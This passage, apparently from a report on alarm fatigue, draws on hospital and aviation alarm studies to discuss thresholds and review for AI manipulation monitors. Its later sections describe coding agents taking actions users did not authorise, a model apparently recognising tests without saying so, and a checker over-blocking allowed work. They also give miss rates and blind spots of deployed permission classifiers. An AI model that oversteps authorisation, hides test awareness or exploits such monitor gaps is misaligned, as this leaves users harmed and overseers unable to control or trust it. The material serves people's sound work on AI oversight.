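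It can also be hard to tell which alarms are unnecessary. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The researchers realised that some might have stopped because a nurse had given the baby more oxygen, so these alarms were not all clearly safe to delay.

Some changes reduce false alarms without moving the threshold. In one before-and-after study, alarms fell by 46% after a switch to daily electrode replacement. The *Systematic Review* found mixed safety results for wider alarm limits and alarm delays, but no adverse outcomes from better electrodes and wires. For a manipulation monitor, the equivalent would be a detector that distinguishes lessons about fraud from attempts to commit it.

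Hospitals may keep useless alerts for legal reasons. According to PSNet, developers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning.

### Did staff respond better afterwards?

The main argument for a stricter threshold is that people will pay more attention to the alarms that remain. Few hospital studies test this directly, and those that do report small improvements. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, nurses set alarm thresholds themselves. The share of alarms that drew any visible response rose from 65% to 69% in a children's intensive care unit and stayed at 50% in an adult one, although most nurses in both units reported more confidence in setting thresholds. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before the intervention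 and 47% afterwards.

Even a clear rise in the response rate may not mean that anyone is paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before irrelevant ones were removed and 86% afterwards. If the hospital had removed 50 of every 93 alerts they overrode, pharmacists would have overridden 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any of those 50 differently. Removing the alerts would still save time, but the lower override rate would not be evidence that alert fatigue had fallen. To measure attention, a hospital would have to compare responses to the same kinds of important alert before and after the change.

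Recent trials have also focused on alarms and staff. A randomised trial, *The effect of a clinical approach to ventilator alarm management* (2025), reported fewer of the common ventilator alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) aimed to improve how 115 intensive care nurses handled alarms and to reduce their fatigue. Fewer alarms, better alarm handling and less fatigue do not by themselves show whether patients came to harm.

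### From the bedside to the review queue

Nurses can often judge an alarm before they answer it. They know the patient, recognise the type of alarm, and may see through the door that a child is sitting up and playing. A manipulation reviewer who gets a list of identical-looking flags has none of this information until they open the conversation. Labelling each flag with the kind of manipulation detected and its potential severity might let reviewers prioritise as the Philadelphia nurses did, but only if the labels were accurate.

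Reviewers of AI outputs usually have more time than nurses, who may have only minutes to save a patient, so that even a short delay before an alarm is risky. A manipulation monitor can often wait for more of the conversation before raising a flag, unless the user is about to do something hard to reverse, such as transferring their savings. However, waiting removes false alarms in hospitals largely because patients' readings often return to normal, whereas a manipulative reply stays in the conversation. A monitor that waited for a second suspicious reply would miss cases where one was enough to manipulate the user.

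Hospitals also find out about many of the emergencies their alarms miss. A cardiac arrest usually becomes obvious whether or not an alarm sounded, so a hospital can count arrests before and after it changes a threshold. A manipulated user may never realise what happened, so the operator of an AI system may not learn that its monitor missed the manipulation.

An operator that raises its threshold can partly make up for this by still reviewing a sample of the outputs that only the old threshold would have flagged. In the bell-curve example, raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 removes 6,353 flags, of which 382 are true. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about 30 manipulative outputs and take about 42 hours to review. A random sample of 500 from all outputs scoring below 3.5 would probably contain none.

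## Aviation accidents and records of pilots' and controllers' responses

Hospitals that reduced the number of alarms mostly did so by widening the limits or adding delays, and the alarms still worked. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control on the Pacific island of Guam, dealt with nuisance alarms there by switching off a low-altitude warning over almost all of its coverage area. Two and a half years later, an airliner hit a hill in the area where the warning had been switched off.

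### Korean Air Flight 801

Korean Air Flight 801 descended too soon while approaching Guam's airport in the early hours of 6 August 1997 and crashed about three miles away, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the US National Transportation Safety Board put the main blame on the crew, because the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach and the other two crew members had not effectively monitored it. The board also named the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to inhibit the low-altitude warning as a contributing cause.

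In this warning system, a computer on the ground compares each aircraft's altitude and predicted path with a map of the terrain, and alerts an air traffic controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. The controller can then warn the crew by radio. Aircraft have to fly low to land, so the software applies separate rules near a runway.

The FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990 to cover a radius of 55 nautical miles. Controllers came to believe that many of its alerts were false. In 1993 the FAA developed new software that blocked every alert within 54 nautical miles, which went into use in February 1995. The system then covered only a ring one nautical mile wide at the outer edge, about 4% of the original area.

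FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, but nobody made sure it ended. In July 1995, FAA evaluators noted the blocked alerts as information that required no action. New software in April 1996 kept the block, and the report on another evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it.

After the crash, investigators simulated the flight with the system's original settings and found that the system would have given a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB considered that enough time for controllers to warn the crew and for the crew to avoid the hill. The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the accident, having adjusted it to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. So it was evidently possible to reduce false alerts without turning the warning off.

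An operator comparing thresholds for a manipulation monitor should therefore consider how long each one is likely to stay in use. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 2.5 catches 691 manipulative outputs per million and a threshold of 3.5 catches 309. If staff tolerate the lower threshold for one year and then switch the monitor off for two, it catches an average of about 230 per million over the three years, fewer than the higher threshold would have caught. The lower threshold has to stay in use at least 45% of the time to catch as many.

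An operator that has to mute some flags can limit the damage by muting as few as possible, such as only those from one novelist's account, and by setting a date when the mute ends unless someone renews it.

Even a working alert might not have saved Flight 801. The approach controller was supposed to keep watching the flight on radar but did not. A second warning system, which the FAA had not inhibited, displayed a silent alert about six seconds before the crash, and the controller didn't notice it. About nine seconds before impact, a cockpit system warned the crew that the aircraft was sinking too fast, and the first officer replied "sink rate okay". The NTSB does not attribute this reply to earlier false alarms.

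Even if the alert had not been blocked, the approach controller who received it could not have warned the crew directly, because the crew had already switched to the airport tower's radio frequency. The controller would have had to relay the warning through the tower, which had no working radar display. A manipulation flag can lose time in the same way if the reviewer who opens it has to ask another team to stop the conversation.

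### Northwest Flight 255

Writers on alarm fatigue could easily give too much weight to the crash of Northwest Airlines Flight 255, which killed 154 people on board and two on the ground just after the plane left Detroit on 16 August 1987. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, which help the wings produce lift at low speed, and the warning that should have alerted them had no electrical power.

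Investigators traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1988) gives three possible explanations: someone opened the breaker deliberately, it tripped without the crew noticing, or it looked closed but did not conduct. Someone might have opened it out of annoyance at nuisance warnings, but the cockpit recording, which covered the half-hour before the crash, contained none. Investigators also found no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker. They still couldn't rule out that someone had opened it, partly because the same power supply fed several other warnings that might have annoyed a crew earlier. A list of the board's findings published by the FAA (2022) also states that the way the power failed "could not be determined".

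The accident is better evidence of a different problem, which is that people may not notice when a warning system stops working. The unit's fault light came on only for faults inside the unit, not for a loss of power. The NTSB wanted the light to cover both and supported a change to the checklist so that crews would test the warning themselves.

A manipulation monitor that has stopped receiving text also looks much like one that has found nothing. At a threshold of 3.5, a service with a million outputs a day would normally produce about 541 flags, so reviewers would notice an empty queue. But a category that averages one flag a day will have none on about 37% of days, so a fault there could go unnoticed for weeks. Sending a known manipulative example through the whole system every day, from the chatbot's output to the reviewer's screen, would reveal the fault much sooner.

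### What incident reports can and can't show

Accidents are too rare to show how common alarm problems are, so researchers have also searched databases of less serious events. They tabulated true, false and missed alarms in three US collections: reports that aviation staff submit to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NTSB records, and US Army aviation safety records. Alarm problems were frequent across different kinds of flying, and false alarms remained a significant concern.

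Such counts can't be turned into rates. Suppose pilots report one in 1,000 false alarms, because they are routine, and one in 10 misses, because they are frightening. A database with 100 reports of false alarms and 10 of misses would then reflect 100,000 false alarms and 100 misses, a ratio of 1,000 to one rather than ten to one. The database also leaves out most of the occasions when an alarm sounded and the pilot responded correctly, so it can't show what share of alarms pilots ignore. *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance*, which used the same kind of report, identifies the main shortcoming as bias in what people perceive and in what motivates them to report it.

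Incident reports are more useful for finding out how a particular alarm misleads people. Travel Weekly's *Analysis shows pilots often ignore Boeing 737 cockpit alarm* describes a horn that sounds before take-off if the aircraft is not configured properly for flight, and in the air if there is a problem with cabin pressure. Pilots frequently mistook the pressure warning for the configuration warning, which no longer applied, and concluded that it was a false alarm. Faulty equipment added to the problem and was involved in about a quarter of the 100 warning-horn incidents in the analysis.

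In this case, pilots dismissed a correct alarm because they didn't know what it meant. People reviewing AI outputs for manipulation could make the same mistake if one label, such as "emotional pressure", covered both mildly pushy remarks and threats. After closing dozens of flags for pushy remarks, a reviewer might assume that the next flag with that label was for another pushy remark.

An operator's complaints log has the same limits as an incident database. If it contains 40 complaints about blocked replies and two about missed manipulation, the operator can learn from each case but should not conclude that wrongly blocked replies are 20 times as common.

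### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Radar recordings avoid the reporting problem because they show every alert and what the aircraft did afterwards. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used them to look for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers. At five air traffic control facilities, they examined 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may soon be too close together. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, how long this took, and whether the aircraft ended up too close.

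Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Across facilities, a higher share of false alerts was not associated with more true alerts going unanswered, slower responses, or more aircraft getting too close to each other.

One reason is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They watch the traffic all the time, and Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared. A laboratory volunteer who can't check an alarm has no other information to act on.

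False alerts also make more sense to a controller than to a volunteer. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards another, but the controller has told it to level off 1,000 feet below. Software that projects the climb forward may predict a conflict. The alert is false, but the aircraft are converging, and the controller can see why the software raised it. Such an alert may damage trust less than one with no apparent cause.

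The result may also conflict less with the laboratory findings than it seems to. About 53% of these alerts were true, and Getty and colleagues' volunteers mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true. The facilities may not have had enough false alerts to produce a cry-wolf effect. The comparison also rests on only five facilities, with an average of about 53 true alerts each. If controllers at one facility failed to respond to 10% of true alerts, that would be about five cases, and chance alone could easily make it two or eight.

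Other studies of controllers' alerts mostly found larger shares that were false or needed no action:

| Study | Type of alert | Share false or nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Conflict, between airports | 47% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Conflict, between airports | 62% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Low altitude, between airports | 91% |
| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Conflict, near airports | 44% |
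| Friedman-Berg and colleagues | Low altitude, near airports | 61% |
| *The impacts of systematic false alarms* | Conflict, West African upper airspace | 99% |

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated how common nuisance alerts were, partly from how long alerts lasted and how often controllers responded. An alert that a controller wrongly ignored could therefore count as a nuisance, so the estimates can't show whether controllers neglected alerts that mattered. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) reported that most of the alerts it examined got no response. Many of those alerts were very brief, so the lack of a response is not by itself a sign of fatigue.

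The last row comes from *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), in which experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false. That is a precision of 0.6%, lower than the manipulation monitor's 1.4% at the 1.5 threshold. The controllers received only about one alert a day, so they had plenty of time to check each one but very little reason to expect it to be true. Wickens and colleagues' reassuring result comes from much more reliable alerts, so it may not hold for these controllers.

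### Flags that show their evidence

The air traffic study supports showing reviewers why the monitor flagged an output. A reviewer who sees only a score of 0.72 can't tell a reasonable mistake from a malfunction. If the flag shows the suspicious sentence, the messages before it and the suspected type of manipulation, the reviewer may see at once that the sentence comes from a lesson about fraud. The flag is still false, but it's as understandable as the alert about the climbing aircraft, and the reviewer can close it quickly.

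This gives reviewers only part of what controllers have. Controllers see all the traffic in their area and can act before an alert sounds. Manipulation reviewers usually see only what the monitor sends them, so they can't anticipate a flag, and if they stop trusting the monitor, they have no other view of the conversations. Meyer's results suggest that highlighting can also sway reviewers when it is wrong.

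An operator could test the idea by giving two groups of reviewers the same flags and showing the evidence to only one group. If the evidence helps, that group should dismiss false flags faster and uphold at least as many true ones. Faster work alone would not show that the evidence helps, since reviewers might be reading only the highlighted sentence.

### Redesigning cockpit warnings

Aircraft makers have reduced nuisance warnings in the cockpit mainly by giving the warning system better information or by preventing the situations that set it off.

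The original ground proximity warning system relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. It could not detect a mountain ahead, and an ordinary approach over hilly ground could resemble a dangerous descent. The enhanced version also compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map, so it can warn earlier of a hill ahead and stay silent when the aircraft is low because it is landing on a runway.

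In the bell-curve example, better information of this kind would move the two curves further apart. If the separation rose from 3.0 to 3.5 standard deviations, the operator could raise the threshold from 2.5 to 3.0 and still catch 691 manipulative outputs, while false flags would fall from 6,203 to about 1,350. For a manipulation monitor, the equivalent of a terrain map might be a record that the service is a fiction-writing tool, or the part of the conversation where the user asked for examples of scams.

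The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) had similar early problems. It tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems possible, gives pilots a "resolution advisory", which may tell them to climb, descend or level off. *Interim Reports Give TCAS Mixed Reviews* (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992) reports that during the system's first large-scale field tests, pilots and controllers encountered false alarms during arrivals and departures at some airports. The problems included advisories when aircraft were already properly separated, alerts about aircraft on parallel runways or on the ground, and encounters in which an aircraft was climbing or descending fast.

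Airbus describes a later function that reduces advisories in congested airspace. It makes an aircraft approach its assigned altitude more gently when there is traffic nearby, so TCAS is less likely to predict a collision. This removes a cause of nuisance alarms without making the alarm less sensitive. The developer of a chatbot could similarly train it to stop flattering users in tax answers, which would remove those flags from the queue, and the monitor could still detect flattery elsewhere.

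A second Airbus function makes advisories easier for crews to follow, by having the autopilot fly them or by guiding the pilot through them. It doesn't affect how many advisories there are.

### How often pilots follow collision-avoidance advisories

The most extensive figures come from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes EUROCONTROL's analysis of radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of TCAS advisories. In 58% of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that pilots flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases.

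The result depends on when the researchers checked. Compliance was markedly higher twelve seconds after the advisory, though pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. But FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that about half of pilots did not climb or descend fast enough. An operator measuring compliance with manipulation flags would also have to choose when to check, since a team that opens few flags within an hour may open most of them within a day.

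Radar also gives an imperfect view of what pilots did. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), classifies responses by two methods. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* suggests that researchers may need recordings from the aircraft to determine which method is better, but it still concludes that compliance is low.

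An earlier EUROCONTROL study, as reported by Fortune (2015), found that roughly 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action after a first warning and 36% after a follow-up warning. Compliance may appear to have worsened since then, but the earlier study used a sample of just over 800 flights and a different method, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether the redesigns made pilots more willing to follow advisories.

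The radar data also do not show that false alarms caused the poor compliance, because they record how the aircraft moved, not what the pilots thought of the warning. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary, while others may have tried to follow it and made a mistake. *TCAS RA Survey* points to gaps in training. Pilots practised the less common advisories, such as climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of pilots in cases where an advisory was not followed reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

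Failures to follow TCAS advisories matter even if fatigue is not the cause. Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* gives an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious cases in which aircraft came too close together and rated seven as the most severe. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed an advisory.

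Any one pilot rarely receives an advisory, so a poor response can come from lack of practice as well as from too many alarms. A stricter manipulation threshold would create a similar risk for reviewers, who might go months without having to stop a conversation or contact a user at once. Regular drills with realistic cases would let them practise the whole response, including the steps after they correctly uphold a flag.

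## Deployed AI monitors and alternatives to a single threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures from overseeing coding agents, which write and run software, in daily use. The figures don't cover manipulation, but the oversight problem is similar because nearly everything that the human reviewers and automated monitors check is harmless.

### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This suggests that many users click by reflex, but attentive users would also approve nearly every command if nearly every command were safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, they could refuse all the dangerous ones and still approve 99.9%. The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands is better evidence that people stop reading.

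By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they don't simply approve whatever they see. They may pay more attention to plans because plans are less frequent and matter more to the result. But a plan can also be wrong in many more ways than a routine command, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

The settings users choose are more informative. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

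Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Such harm was identified in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those where an automated classifier approved them.

This comparison favours the classifier, but it leaves out the sessions that weren't flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with six seriously harmful sessions in each group. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though harm was equally common in both groups. Users also chose how to work, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier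 tasks.

### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI used a monitor to check its staff's coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. The monitor covered tens of millions of sessions over five months, IT Brief UK reported. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI escalated to its safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No session outside testing triggered the highest level, reserved for rare, serious cases such as coherent scheming.

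A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so reviewers could spend an hour on each without falling behind. However, alerts can be few either because misbehaviour is rare or because the threshold is strict. If there were 30 million sessions, about one in 30,000 led to an alert. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of about 4.8 would raise flags at that rate and catch only about 3% of manipulative outputs.

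OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some that nobody had. This is a useful check, but employees probably report the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The strength of the check also depends on the number of reports. With 20 reports, a monitor that catches only 86% of cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging them all.

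These figures don't show what share of the 1,000 alerts reviewers upheld, which would be the precision after review, or how much misbehaviour the monitor or its reviewers missed. Anthropic's approval rates likewise don't show how many approvals and refusals were correct. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how well they oversee their agents, and gives a snapshot of the company's own measurements. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, which would let them check such figures.

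The closest measurements for manipulation, such as the overselling rate in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, are of how often it happens. An operator can use such a rate to estimate how many flags to expect, but not how well reviewers will handle them.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. The first stage outputs yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows an action, the action runs. If it flags the action, a second stage evaluates the same information with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

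Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The next table applies these rates to a million outputs, 1,000 of them manipulative.

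| | True flags | Misses | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 934 | 66 | 84,915 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |

The second stage removes about 80,900 false flags and 104 true ones, or about 780 false flags for every true one. At five minutes a flag, that saves 65 hours of review for each true flag lost, so the second stage is worth having unless missing a true case is worse than spending 65 hours on false flags.

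In the bell-curve model, Anthropic could not have matched the cascade by making the first stage stricter. The first stage's error rates imply a separation of about 2.9 standard deviations. Raising its threshold until it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions would cut its sensitivity to about 59%, compared with 83% for the cascade. The cascade does better because its second stage judges actions more carefully, whereas raising the threshold only changes the score at which the first stage blocks them.

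These estimates depend on only 52 dangerous cases. The 17% miss rate corresponds to nine of them, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had noticed it afterwards, so the sample may lack the subtlest ones.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up their work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change that did more good than harm. A manipulation monitor could similarly treat a user's request for a fitness chatbot to be strict as consent to being shamed about their body.

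Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to a bad decision. A manipulation monitor can't use this safeguard because the persuasive text is what it has to assess.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

A second stage improves precision only if it rejects harmless outputs that the first stage flagged. Anthropic's second stage rejected about 95% of these false alarms, even though both stages used the same model and received the same information. The first stage was deliberately overcautious, so many of its false alarms may have been easy to dismiss with a little reasoning.

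A manipulation monitor's false flags might be harder to dismiss. If the first stage flags a lesson about fraud as attempted fraud, the second may too. The next table holds constant the first stage's 84,915 false flags and the 830 true flags that survive both stages, and varies how many of the false flags the second stage upholds.

| Share of false flags the second stage upholds | False flags left | Precision |
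|---|---|---|
| 4.7%, as in Claude Code | 3,996 | 17% |
| 20% | 16,983 | 4.7% |
| 50% | 42,458 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 84,915 | 1.0% |

In the last row, the second stage keeps every false flag and drops 104 true ones, so precision is slightly lower than with the first stage alone.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades of detectors for spotting requests for information about biological weapons. Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest detector alone, although their first stage was much weaker. The researchers think the two detectors' errors were uncorrelated, so the weaker one screened out many harmless inputs that the stronger one would have wrongly flagged.

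For given miss rates, a cascade catches more manipulative outputs when its stages miss the same ones, because it loses an output if either stage misses it. If two detectors each miss 10% of manipulative outputs independently, the cascade misses 19%, but if they miss the same ones, it misses only 10%. The ideal second stage therefore clears the harmless outputs that the first stage flagged and keeps the manipulative ones flagged.

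Cascades also use less compute, because the larger detector runs on only a few inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cut compute more than tenfold, without significantly reducing performance, by adding a simple first stage that reads the main model's internal activity. If the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the second and passes on 8.5% of harmless outputs, the cascade uses about 9.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything.

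The drawback is that the second stage can't catch anything the first stage lets through, so the first threshold has to be low. Cunningham and colleagues suggest either combining both stages' scores or having the first stage sort inputs into harmless, harmful and uncertain, and pass on only the uncertain ones.

Human reviewers can form a third stage. They would need about 400 hours to review the 4,826 flags left after both automated stages, compared with about 7,150 hours for every flag from the first stage. If they upheld 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, precision would rise from 17% to 79%. It would rise to only 38% if they shared more of the detectors' mistakes and upheld 30% of the false flags.

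### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A detector that draws on different evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. It can examine a model's activations (the numbers that represent the model's internal state while it works) rather than only its text.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a second model's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. Descriptions score better in training when they allow a more accurate reconstruction, so they have to carry information about the original activations. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model apparently recognised a test without saying so.

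Such a tool might help a manipulation monitor detect whether a chatbot that makes a false claim internally represents it as false. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a readable description may be wrong.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, warns that monitors that read only a model's text may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Until an operator has tested such a monitor on manipulation, it is safer to use it alongside a text monitor than instead of one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and where they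 fail.

### Tests on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found much higher error rates for Claude Code's classifier when requests were deliberately ambiguous. The researchers built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 requests for tasks such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but didn't specify exactly what the agent was allowed to change. The researchers compared 253 of the agent's actions with an answer key.

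The system let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 37% of the actions in the test were of kinds that the product doesn't send to the classifier. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did check, it blocked about 30% of those that went too far and 32% of those that were permitted, which is no better than chance. Flags from such a monitor are uninformative at any threshold.

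Ji and colleagues point out that these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the workload was very different. Their benchmark measures performance on the hardest requests rather than on a typical day's requests.

A follow-up suggests that the main problem was missing rules. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't mention this limit, and the permission checker approved deleting someone else's. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

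The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The table combines the misses for the 132 actions with missing rules and similar cases.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | Allowed actions blocked, original request | Allowed actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
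| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold can't achieve. In bell-curve terms, the separation rose from about zero to between 2.5 and 3.5 standard deviations. This is a best case, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and real instructions will be less complete. The samples were also small. Only 24 of the bad actions came from Claude Code, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three separate runs.

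Using a stronger model as the checker didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In a separate set of 224 allowed actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Extra context helped only after the researchers had stated the rules. Across ten model settings, showing the checker the results of the agent's earlier steps raised the miss rate from 58% to 62% without the rules, but lowered it from 9% to 2% with them. A manipulation monitor for a sales chatbot might likewise need both a rule and the facts. If the rule allows real deadlines but not invented ones, the monitor can check a "last day" offer against the shop's records, but with the records alone it has no standard for judging the offer.

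The operator must also specify whether low severity can excuse a violation. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 30 of the bad actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, then approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible or limited in scale. A manipulation monitor could similarly recognise flattery and let it pass as harmless. That may be the right decision, but the operator should make it deliberately and record whether an output is manipulative separately from how harmful it is.

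Agents also behaved better when they were told the rules. In the original runs, 91 of 384 tasks ended with changes that the user had not authorised. When Yang and colleagues repeated all 384 tasks with the rules stated, no agent proposed an unauthorised change. Giving a chatbot the same rules as its monitor may therefore prevent some manipulative outputs, leaving fewer for the monitor to catch.

### Making false alarms cheaper

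When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm usually results in one retry. The system stops and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

An operator could treat suspicious chatbot replies the same way. Before the user sees the reply about the caring parent, the system could ask the chatbot to rewrite it without the guilt. A false alarm would take a few seconds instead of five minutes of a reviewer's time, so the cost rule gives a lower threshold. In the bell-curve example, when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag, the best threshold is 2.5 and the monitor catches 691 manipulative outputs. If a false flag were a tenth as bad, the best threshold would be about 1.7. The monitor would catch about 898 manipulative outputs, and the chatbot would needlessly rewrite about 41,700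 harmless replies.

Rewriting flagged drafts works only if the second draft is less manipulative. If half of the new drafts still manipulated the user, the system would prevent only about 449 cases, fewer than the stricter monitor would prevent if its reviewers stopped everything it caught. Rewriting can also do harm when the first draft was right. For example, if the monitor wrongly flags advice to call an ambulance for chest pain, the rewrite may make the advice less urgent.

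False alarms that cause little disruption can also go unnoticed, because nobody has much reason to complain. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and describes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false positives alone could produce that figure. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block. Someone has to examine a sample of the blocks to find out how many were justified.

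### Flags that show how likely they are to be true

A monitor can show how likely each flag is to be true instead of giving every flag the same label. The next table divides the flags raised at the 1.5 threshold into three grades. The last column is based on the assumption that discouraged reviewers respond to each grade in proportion to its precision.

| Score | True flags | False flags | Precision | Cases caught |
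|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 or more | 309 | 232 | 57% | 176 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 382 | 5,971 | 6% | 23 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 242 | 60,537 | 0.4% | 1 |

Reviewers would catch 200 cases in total, compared with 13 if every flag looked the same. They would act on 933 flags either way, but with grades they would spend more of that effort on flags likely to be true.

People seem to use such grades. Hospital staff in the Swedish and Philadelphia studies answered the most serious alarms far faster than the rest. A ranked queue has much the same effect and makes better use of limited time, but grades are more practical when flags arrive throughout the day and reviewers have to act before they can compare them.

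Grading flags by likelihood keeps reviewers attentive to the most likely cases but leaves less attention for the others. In the example, 624 of the 933 true flags fall in the two lower grades, and reviewers catch only 24 of those 624. The labels also become misleading if prevalence changes. If manipulation were ten times rarer, only about 12% of flags in the top grade would be true, instead of 57%. An operator should therefore check the labels separately on each service. It should also grade potential harm as well as likelihood, so that a possible threat doesn't rank below probable flattery.

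### Combining evidence from several outputs

A series of replies may give strong evidence of manipulation even when a single reply gives only weak evidence. The result depends on how the monitor combines the replies' scores, and averaging can hide a few high ones. If a conversation has 50 replies, of which three in a row score 0.9 and the other 47 score 0.1, the average is only about 0.15.

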